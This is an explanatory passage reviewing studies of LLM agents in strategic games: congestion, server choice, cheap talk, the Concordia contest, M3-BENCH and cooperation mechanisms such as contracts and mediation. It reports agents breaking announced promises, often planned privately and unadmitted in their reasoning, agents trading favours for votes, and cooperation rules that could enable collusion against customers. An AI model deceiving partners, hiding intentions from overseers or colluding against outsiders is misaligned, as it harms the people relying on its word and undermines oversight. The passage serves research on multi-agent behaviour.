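The warning affected other models in the same direction but by different amounts, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 Mini did better under the warning when it could reason, averaging 70 to 75 minutes. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when they received only the tip. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

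Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, with habits that were fairly stable over the game, while the GPT agents nearly all behaved alike. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT groups also did better when only some members received the warning. Groups of 20 agents averaged 65 minutes when five received it and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 when none received it and 95 when all did.

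When people and GPT agents shared the roads, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey fell to 71 minutes, from about 96 in groups made up only of agents. But the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If the agents had been travelling for human users, those users' longer journeys would have made the other people's short ones possible.

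### Nine jobs and two servers

The drivers may have failed because they thought too much about one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), the same researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, reported a similar failure among agents that had only correct information about a resource. They simulated two computer servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Server A had recovered from an outage, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it.

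The group of nine agents could finish eight jobs if six or seven chose A and the rest chose B. The researchers showed every agent a record of a job that A had just completed. All nine agents, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, then chose A, so six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused. Each agent had a six-in-nine chance of success at A, but any one of them could have switched to B and been certain to succeed.

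GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved almost identically to Haiku and also finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent more than two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server and finished 4.9 on average. All the Haiku agents still chose A when the researchers told them that nine agents were active, so not knowing how many others were competing doesn't explain the crowding.

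The agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so each had the same probability of choosing A. If that probability is close to 1, the whole group goes to A. Such a group does best when each agent independently chooses A with probability 0.74, which gives an average of 7.4 finished jobs. It can't reliably reach 8, because sometimes too many agents choose the same server by chance. To do better, the agents need something that distinguishes them. The shared coin in Chicken worked because the two drivers already had different names, so heads could mean that one swerves and the other goes straight.

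Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a number between 0 and 1 to the prompts, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The researchers used the same set of prompts in both cases and changed only how they grouped them. This table gives the average number of finished jobs:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
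|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For Sol and Gemini, the overall share of requests to A was nearly the same whether the agents in a group had the same number or different ones, so the gain came from which agents were grouped together. In an earlier run, Sol had always chosen A when its number was below 0.7 and usually chosen B when it was higher. Nine agents with the same number therefore tended to choose the same server, sometimes the wrong one, while nine with different numbers split between A and B.

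Haiku ignored the numbers but followed an explicit rule. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and all the others to use A, they did exactly that and finished about 7.5 jobs. With only six jobs left, or with a second chance to submit, Haiku's agents still all chose A, but they lost nothing because there was enough room or time.

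## Negotiation, promises and hidden information

If the nine agents that crowded onto one server had talked first, two of them could have offered to use the other server and prevented the crowding. Conversation lets players announce what they will do, although these announcements aren't binding. They can also reveal, hide or misstate facts that only they know. And they can argue, so the outcome may depend on who is more persuasive, which a payoff table doesn't represent.

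Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs and does not bind the sender. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) disagreed with two assumptions that other economists sometimes made, that such talk leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it.

### When a costless message is believable

Suppose a garage has inspected a customer's car and knows whether the brakes are worn. The customer knows only that one car in three of this kind has worn brakes. She gets 2 points if she makes the right choice, which is to repair worn brakes and leave sound ones alone. The garage also gets 2 points when she chooses correctly, because satisfied customers come back, and it earns b points on any repair:

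| Brakes | Customer pays for the repair (customer, garage) | Customer declines (customer, garage) |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | 2, 2 + b | 0, 0 |
| Sound | 0, b | 2, 2 |

If b is 1, the customer can believe the garage, because when the brakes are sound, a lie would earn it 1 point and the truth earns it 2. If b is 3, the lie earns 3, so the garage will call the brakes worn whatever it finds, and she learns nothing from what it says. She then does best to decline every time, and both sides average 4/3 points. If something could hold the garage to the truth, she would average 2 points and the garage 3. The garage loses points because it can't make itself believed, which is why Schelling thought the ability to bind oneself was valuable.

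*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the general point for a model of two groups in conflict: a message that takes no effort to send carries no information when every type of sender wants the same response to it. Making the message slightly harder for some types to send than for others can restore some of the information. In the example, the garage might have to show a photograph of the worn part, which is easy to take when the part is worn and hard to fake when it isn't.

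Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. If the customer ignores everything she hears, the garage has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if its words are random, she is right to ignore them. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when b is 1.

A promise can be tested by asking what the speaker would gain if it were false. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" is not credible, because a player who plans to defect also wants the partner to cooperate. In Battle of the Sexes, "I am going to the ballet" is credible, because if the partner believes it and goes, the speaker does best by going too. In the Stag Hunt, the credibility of a promise to hunt stag depends on the exact payoffs. If a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing by making that promise falsely. But in the *NetworkGames* version,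 a hare hunter earned 3 when the partner hunted stag and only 1 otherwise, so a player would promise to hunt stag whichever they planned to hunt.

People don't follow this theory closely. In the research reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), senders reveal more than the theory predicts, while receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes discount them too heavily. In larger groups, talk also lets a coalition choose among several equilibria, according to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026).

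### From Cicero to the Concordia contest

The board game Diplomacy depends on negotiation, but no rule makes players keep their word. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported that their agent Cicero played the game at a human level. They had built Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning.

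The Concordia contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested whether agents could cooperate in situations and with partners that their designers had never seen. In the setup described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), an agent reads a description of its surroundings in ordinary language and writes the action it will attempt. A second language model, the game master, determines the result and gives the characters a description of what they observe. Another model converts the outcome into points.

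The contest used five settings, with the time, place and number of players changing between scenarios:

| Setting | What the characters have to do |
|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike |
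| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers |

In one haggling scene, a merchant with bruised apples told the buyer, "I paid two coins a piece for them". Any seller would want the buyer to believe this whether or not it was true, so the claim should carry little weight.

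All the entrants used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it. This code could store memories, do calculations or break a decision into steps. As in Melting Pot, agents were sometimes in the majority and sometimes outnumbered by strangers. The organisers gave the strangers habits such as stubbornness, naive generosity or cooperating only with cooperators. Entrants could practise on public scenarios for two months before the organisers ran the final agents on 14 private ones.

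The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

Before the contest began, the designers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which means enforcing norms, for example by penalising people who exploit cooperators. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at enforcing norms. These estimates are rough, because eight overlapping labels on 14 scenarios make it hard to separate the effect of one skill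 from a scenario's other features.

Strong results in one setting also carried over poorly to others. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. The agent that led the main evaluation chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. When it then played the other four leading agents and the baseline, it came last of the six by Elo rating, a method from chess that turns wins and losses into one number. It ranked fourth under three other methods. The agent that won this final round had placed fourth in the main evaluation. Its designer had told it to look for common ground while keeping its own profit in mind.

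Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the scene, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The change in ranking is more relevant today because all the agents ran on the same model and only their partners and scenarios changed.

### Separate scores for actions, reasons and messages

Many entrants in the contest complained that their agents said one thing and did another, which a single score per scene can't reveal. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, therefore scored actions, stated reasons and messages separately. They tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, divided into four levels of six:

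1. Two players meet once, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma or an ultimatum over how to split a sum.
2. Two players deal with each other repeatedly, for example as lender and borrower, or as partners in an insurance scheme where either could make a false claim.
3. Groups share a resource, fund a public good or vote on rules.
4. Players hide something from one another, as in simplified poker, an auction with a private channel for collusion, or Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest.

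The researchers prompted the models to maximise their own total payoff. In each round, a model returned a message, an action and a reason of at most 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In most games, they compared play with and without messages.

The action score comes from fixed formulas and measures more than payoff. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it averages six measures, including cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness, and deducts points for defecting in the last two rounds. A model therefore scores lower if it follows its instructions and defects when no punishment is possible. The reasoning score rewards things like planning ahead and thinking about the opponent's motives. The message score covers clarity, credibility and whether the player's actions match its words.

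These are average scores out of 100 for the fourth level, where the differences were largest:

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Messages | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 2.5 |
| Grok-4.1 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 2.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini-3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 | 22.2 |
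| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 |

Xie and colleagues call the pattern in the last three rows "overthink-undercommunicate". These three models have the best reasoning scores and some of the worst message scores, while their actions are about as good as people's. The two Gemini entries are the most informative comparison because they used the same underlying model, and Deep Think had thinking switched on. Deep Think's reasoning score was 6.5 points higher and its message score 13.2 points lower. But Grok-4.1 also ran with built-in reasoning and has no such gap, so reasoning doesn't always make communication worse.

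The researchers also conclude that people are much more consistent across the three scores than the models, especially at the fourth level. Their figures support this for the reasoning models but not for models in general. Seven of the 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, had a smaller gap between scores than people at that level. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude's three scores were the closest together. People were the most consistent in the simplified poker game.

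Consistency here means that the three scores are close together, so a player who scored 60 on each would count as perfectly consistent. It doesn't directly measure whether a player's actions matched their words. The human scores also have a different basis, because participants received a flat hourly wage for 10 to 12 hours of play, regardless of their points.

### Stated reasons and the model that judges them

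A model's explanation of a choice may not reflect what produced it. Xie and colleagues accept this and say they measure the quality of stated reasoning, not the hidden computation. The reply format makes the problem worse because it puts the action before the reason, so a model that did no thinking beforehand would be explaining a move it had already written down.

Stated reasons can still be useful if they predict behaviour. In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its messages stayed friendly, but self-interest in its stated reasons rose from 34 points in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Someone reading those reasons would have had some warning of the defection. However, this is a single game that the researchers chose as an illustration, and many players are tempted to defect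 when they know which round is the last.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, gathered more systematic evidence by having agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They ran three models in groups through six games of ten rounds each. When an agent broke its announcement, it had usually planned to do so in private. Where deception was most common, this was true in more than 90 per cent of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a single honesty score for a model would mean little.

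A model's reasoning is a less reliable guide to whether it is knowingly breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, nine models departed from their announced moves in about 57 per cent of scenarios across six one-off games. Most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. An overseer who searched their reasoning for such admissions would miss many of these cases, but could catch them all by comparing the announcements with the moves. The 57 per cent includes departures that benefited the other players, so it isn't a rate of selfish lying.

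Some mismatches between what an agent says and does look more like confusion than deceit. In one game printed in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. A judge that sees only the words and the move can't easily tell a lie from a misreading of the payoffs.

M3-BENCH has a second difficulty, which is that Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasons and messages and was also one of the players. It gave itself the highest message score at the fourth level. Xie and colleagues made several checks:

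- Three human experts rated 200 games, and the judge's scores agreed strongly with theirs. Most disagreements were about borderline types of message rather than deception.
- A different judge model reproduced the main findings, including the gap between reasoning and messages.
- Rewording the judge's instructions changed the scores very little.
- They found no statistically significant sign that the judge favoured models from its own company or longer explanations.

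The judge also scored each item five times, and the researchers took the median, which reduces random error but not consistent bias. The checks make it unlikely that the judge produced the large gaps of 22 to 36 points. They offer less support for small differences, such as Claude's 2.1-point lead over people in messages, because a bias too small to detect statistically could produce a difference of that size. The action scores don't depend on the judge.

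### Open defectors and liars

Promises about numbers are easier to check. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied the agents' total contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally, so an agent got back 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed. In some versions the agents could send public messages, private ones or both. Some groups also had a manager that could fine and reward the others. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own earnings.

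The study describes two kinds of defector among its six models. In groups that could neither talk nor appoint a manager, Grok 3 paid something in 16 per cent of decisions, and Qwen Plus never paid anything. When messages were allowed, Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its promises and Grok 0.9 per cent. Other players can plan around an open defector like Grok, but an agent that pays in all 20 tokens because it believes a false promise loses 13.6 of them if nobody else pays.

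But the label "honest defector" combines behavior from two different situations. Grok defected when it had no way to make a promise. Once it could talk in public, it paid an average of 19 tokens out of 20, so it had few promises to break. Qwen continued to hold back tokens when it could talk, and it misled the others in that setting.

The count of broken promises is also approximate. GPT-4o-mini extracted any stated intention from each message and assigned a number to vague ones. A promise counted as broken if the payment differed from it by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter. A general statement of belief in cooperation counted as a promise of about 17.5 tokens, so an agent that made one and paid 10 would have counted as deceptive. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise.

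### Speech, managers and elections

Public speech had a large effect. The table gives the average payment per round, out of 20 tokens, in groups of five copies of one model without a manager:

| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
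| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

The average payment across the six models rose from about 6 tokens to more than 14 when the agents could talk in public. The researchers' main measure captures only part of this increase, because it counts any payment above zero as cooperation. By that measure, Claude already cooperated 100 per cent of the time without messages, although it paid only half its tokens.

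A promise to pay should carry little weight in this game, for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of these models evidently gave public promises more weight. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues likewise found that some models treat an announcement as binding and others as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, their earnings differed from the first round, and the difference lasted through all ten.

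The individual figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only a few times. Gemini paid something in 55.5 per cent of decisions in the silent groups in this table, but in 96 per cent in another experiment with the same rules. Part of its apparent gain from speech may therefore be chance, though Grok's gain is much too large to explain this way.

Seyedin and colleagues also report that managers get defectors to cooperate, because Grok paid in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and 100 per cent with one. However, in this comparison, only the groups with managers could talk. With full communication but no manager, Grok paid in 95 per cent of decisions and Qwen in 62 per cent. With a manager, Qwen paid in 56 to 76 per cent. Communication could therefore explain most of the improvement that the researchers credit to enforcement.

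Groups of five different models give a fairer test because they could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, agents paid something in 99 to 100 per cent of decisions. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the group that didn't. When Qwen and Grok were both present and nobody could fine them, their payments drifted towards zero by the last round. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent paying nearly everything without a manager. In this small set of runs, the other agents' example could keep one defector in a group of five paying, but not two.

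Managers affected Qwen's payments more than its statements. Qwen still broke between 13 and 33 per cent of its promises, depending on the kind of manager. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none when everyone could see whom the manager had fined, and between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent when fines were anonymous. These changes are small, and the researchers give no error bars.

Paying the manager 5 extra tokens per round led more agents to privately offer to trade favours for votes. Only Claude and Qwen made such offers without the salary. When the manager was paid, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made them too, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 decisions. GPT-4o never made any. The parties kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, while voters broke 39 per cent and managers 33 per cent.

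Elections rarely replaced the manager. Every five rounds, the agents made speeches and voted, and the current manager could stand again and vote for itself. Groups of identical models kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Challengers usually split the opposing votes. Seyedin and colleagues treat this as a failure of democratic control, and the worry is reasonable for the mixed groups. In a group of five copies, though, any new manager would have been the same model, so the voters had little to gain from a change.

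## Rules that make cooperation pay

A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a base game that changes what players earn, so that cooperating can be in each player's own interest. For example, the rule might let a manager fine defectors. Letting players send messages does not count, because messages leave the payoffs unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues also require that players keep all their options from the base game and that the rule creates no extra points.

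In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde explains why it can make sense to change the game rather than the agents. The operator of a platform where agents from many companies trade has little control over the agents' goals, but can set rules that apply to all of them. A developer can train or prompt its own agent to be generous, but other developers may not follow, and users may abandon an agent that gives too much away.

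Repetition can sustain cooperation, as the grim trigger calculation showed, and so can reputation, mediation and contracts. The examples below use the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. If that game is played only once, defecting still earns a point more after a non-binding message, after one player has publicly committed to a strategy, or after a third party has recommended an action.

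### Reputation

In a repeated game, a player can retaliate against a partner who defects. In a reputation game, players meet a new partner every round, so someone else has to retaliate. Online marketplaces work this way when buyers check a seller's ratings from earlier customers.

Suppose all players can see their partners' records, cooperate with partners who have always cooperated, and defect against the rest. A player who defects gains a point now but then meets only partners who defect. This is the same trade-off as with grim trigger, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the probability of another round is 1/2 or more.

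The threat of punishment isn't credible, because carrying it out hurts the punisher. Suppose Ana defects against Ben and then meets Carl. Carl is supposed to defect against her, but that would put a defection on his own record, and his later partners would punish him for it. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another round, he expects 5 points from punishing Ana and 8 from letting her exploit him once and keeping his record clean. Ana can work this out too, so she has no reason to expect Carl to punish her.

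A rule called standing solves the problem. A player loses good standing only by defecting against someone who is in good standing. Carl can now punish Ana by defecting without losing his good standing, and he gets 1 point instead of 0. But Carl's next partner has to know why he defected, which requires knowing what Ana did before she met Carl. The record therefore has to include the histories of a player's earlier partners and of their partners.

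### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that can choose an action for any player who delegates the decision to it. It announces its plan in advance. In this game, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
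| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns a point more if B delegates too. Both players delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and each earns 2 points. This works only because the mediator defects on behalf of a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other player could exploit the delegator by defecting.

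### Contracts

A contract here is an agreement to transfer points between players depending on what each does. For example, it might require a player who defects to give the other t points.

1. If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − t for defecting.
2. If B defects, A gets t for cooperating. If A defects as well, the two payments cancel out and A gets 1.
3. In both cases, defecting earns 1 − t more than cooperating, so any payment above 1 point removes the gain from defecting.

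With a payment of 2 points, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is the dominant action, and if both players cooperate, neither pays anything. The contract takes effect only if both sign it. Each gets 2 points if they both sign and 1 if either refuses, so each has a reason to sign if the other does. The requirement that both sign matters because earlier economic work, cited by Tewolde and colleagues, showed that payments promised by each side separately don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract also needs someone to enforce it and payoffs that players can transfer to each other.

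### One theorem for four rules

Tewolde and colleagues' result for repetition is part of a theorem that covers all four rules. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, mediation and contracts can each sustain the payoffs of that outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation with the full record can do so too, if another round is likely enough. Threats are credible because the equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan is a best response from every point the game could reach, even after somebody has broken the plan.

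In each case, the proof has the players follow a path to the better outcome. If anyone leaves the path, they all return to the old equilibrium, which is worse for the player who left too. For mediation and contracts, the path includes choosing the rule: everyone proposes a suitable mediator or contract, approves only that one and uses it if it wins. If players see only their partner's own record, or if the record goes back only a fixed number of rounds, the proof gives only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, whose threats may not be credible.

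The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four rules. A player gains nothing by acting differently if their partners ignore reputations, don't delegate or don't sign. The proof doesn't show that agents will find the cooperative equilibrium.

### Six models under each rule

Tewolde and colleagues had their six models play the same four dilemmas for points, with and without each rule. The reputation games had the same 80 per cent chance of another round as the repeated games. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. The players then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

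This table gives the average payoffs, again from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more:

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
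| Reputation, full record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts rank first on average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they do about as well as mediation, and in the Trust Game repetition does better than either contracts or mediation. The ranking could change with a different set of games.

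In the plain games, selection favours defectors, but under the three rules it favours models that cooperate reliably with one another, and the average rises to nearly 1. The calculation needs a payoff for every combination of models, so it can't be done for reputation, where partners keep changing. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest earnings in the original mix of models but the second-lowest after selection, because its early success had depended on partners that became rare.

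Payoffs can also be divided unequally when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, because it received payments from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged 0.56.

People outside the game may also lose. In the story behind the Traveler's Dilemma, the players are two sellers setting prices, and cooperation means both charge a high price. A rule that helps them do this benefits them at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion.

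### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The rules differ in how much they require of each agent. Once the players have signed a good contract, cooperating is the dominant action, and the newer models nearly always find a dominant action. It also takes only one player to think of a good contract. In most settings, at least one proposal was approved by every player 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and players signed the winning contract even more often.

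Mediation requires one more step, because delegating benefits an agent only if others delegate too. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. This explains why mediation trailed contracts in the original mix of models and caught up after selection had reduced the share of these two models. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

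With repetition and reputation, each agent has to plan over many rounds and guess the others' plans. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A player who expects this has little reason to build a good reputation.

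With the full record, the average fell from 0.32 to 0.23, even though in theory the record should have helped players tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. The sample prompt lists matches inside the histories of other matches, and some appear several times. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour, so a fuller record didn't necessarily lead them to the same judgement.

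But the evidence that more information did harm is weak. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two averages comes from the Trust Game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with five combinations of record length and chance of another round, and the full record did better in two of them. A safer conclusion is that the full record brought no clear benefit.

In those extra runs, when the models had only the partner's own record, average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so the models don't seem to have been weighing future rounds as the theory assumes.

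All these results apply to particular versions of each rule. Tewolde notes that the proposals and votes may have helped mediation and contracts, and that reputation might do better if the players started with a shared norm.

### Contracts and mediators described in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on their stories about AI risks and got a very different ranking. They changed only the prompt, adding a sentence or two in four styles of wording, and tested six models. Without an intervention, the players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 62 per cent of games. A mediator raised this by 31 percentage points and a contract by only 3. The gains from messages, penalties for breaking an agreement, and payments from the other side fell between these two.

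The names hide large differences from the rules that Tewolde and colleagues tested:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Plays for those who delegate, according to a plan that everyone can see | Privately recommends an action to the model |
| Contract | Changes both players' payoffs once both have signed | The prompt states that the other party has bound itself to an action |

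The contract in the prompt binds only the other player. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows that the partner must cooperate still gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. The incentive to defect is as strong as before, and the player no longer has to fear being exploited, so game theory would predict a small effect. The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues used, by contrast, penalize defectors.

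In Chicken, putting a contract in the prompt raised crashes from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent. Each player was told that the other was bound to swerve, although neither was, and the best response to a driver who is bound to swerve is to go straight. Messages announcing that the other player intended to swerve raised crashes to 26 per cent for the same reason.

The mediator succeeded because the models were willing to take advice. The prompt told the model that a respected, independent expert recommended the cooperative action, and the model usually followed the recommendation, even though it doesn't change the incentives in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The recommended action was always part of an outcome that was good for both sides, so testing whether the models judge advice or just follow it would require some bad recommendations.

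Cobben and colleagues' penalties are closer to a real contract, because the prompt states a penalty for the model itself if it breaks the agreement. With penalties, the models chose equilibrium outcomes slightly less often. But the scoring used the original payoffs, without the penalty, and a large enough penalty makes cooperation the equilibrium, so the models may have been responding correctly to the new incentives.

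### Cooperating with a near-copy

Reputation, mediation and contracts all give players a reason to cooperate with a stranger. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) examines another possible reason, that the partner thinks the same way and so will probably make the same choice.

The paper expresses similarity as a number b, the probability that if one player switches to a different action, the other makes the same switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument for cooperating goes as follows:

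1. Suppose both players are cooperating and A considers defecting. With probability b, B defects too and A gets 1. Otherwise A gets 3. The average is b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 if b is above 1/2.
2. Suppose both are defecting and A considers cooperating. With probability b, B cooperates too and A gets 2. Otherwise A gets 0. The average is 2b, which is more than 1 if b is above 1/2.

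By this reasoning, mutual cooperation is stable above 1/2 and mutual defection is not. At b = 0, the players choose independently, and the test is the same as for a Nash equilibrium.

The objection is that A's choice has no effect on B's, and A gets one more point by defecting whatever B does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. The argument for cooperating relies on evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates about facts it doesn't influence. A's cooperation is good evidence that a near-copy of A is cooperating too.

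The objection is least convincing for exact copies with the same prompt, because the same computation produces both answers. It is harder to dismiss when two models merely gave the same answers to most of the questions in a test, since they could still differ on this one. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, without trying to settle the dispute, and accept that a causal decision theorist would defect at any level of similarity. They also cite an Anthropic evaluation that found more capable models tended to view evidential reasoning more favourably.

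Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, without explaining where it came from, and had them play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma for points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models never cooperated at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

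GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score, and its reasoning tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 (70 per cent of the time) and never at the highest scores. GPT-4o randomised throughout.

The range from 60 to 80 per cent fits the way many of the models reasoned. They treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. Most assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, which makes cooperation worthwhile above 50 per cent. A few assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. The models mostly wrote about their own payoff and rarely about the total, so they seem to have cooperated because they thought it would earn them more.

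### When the score means nothing

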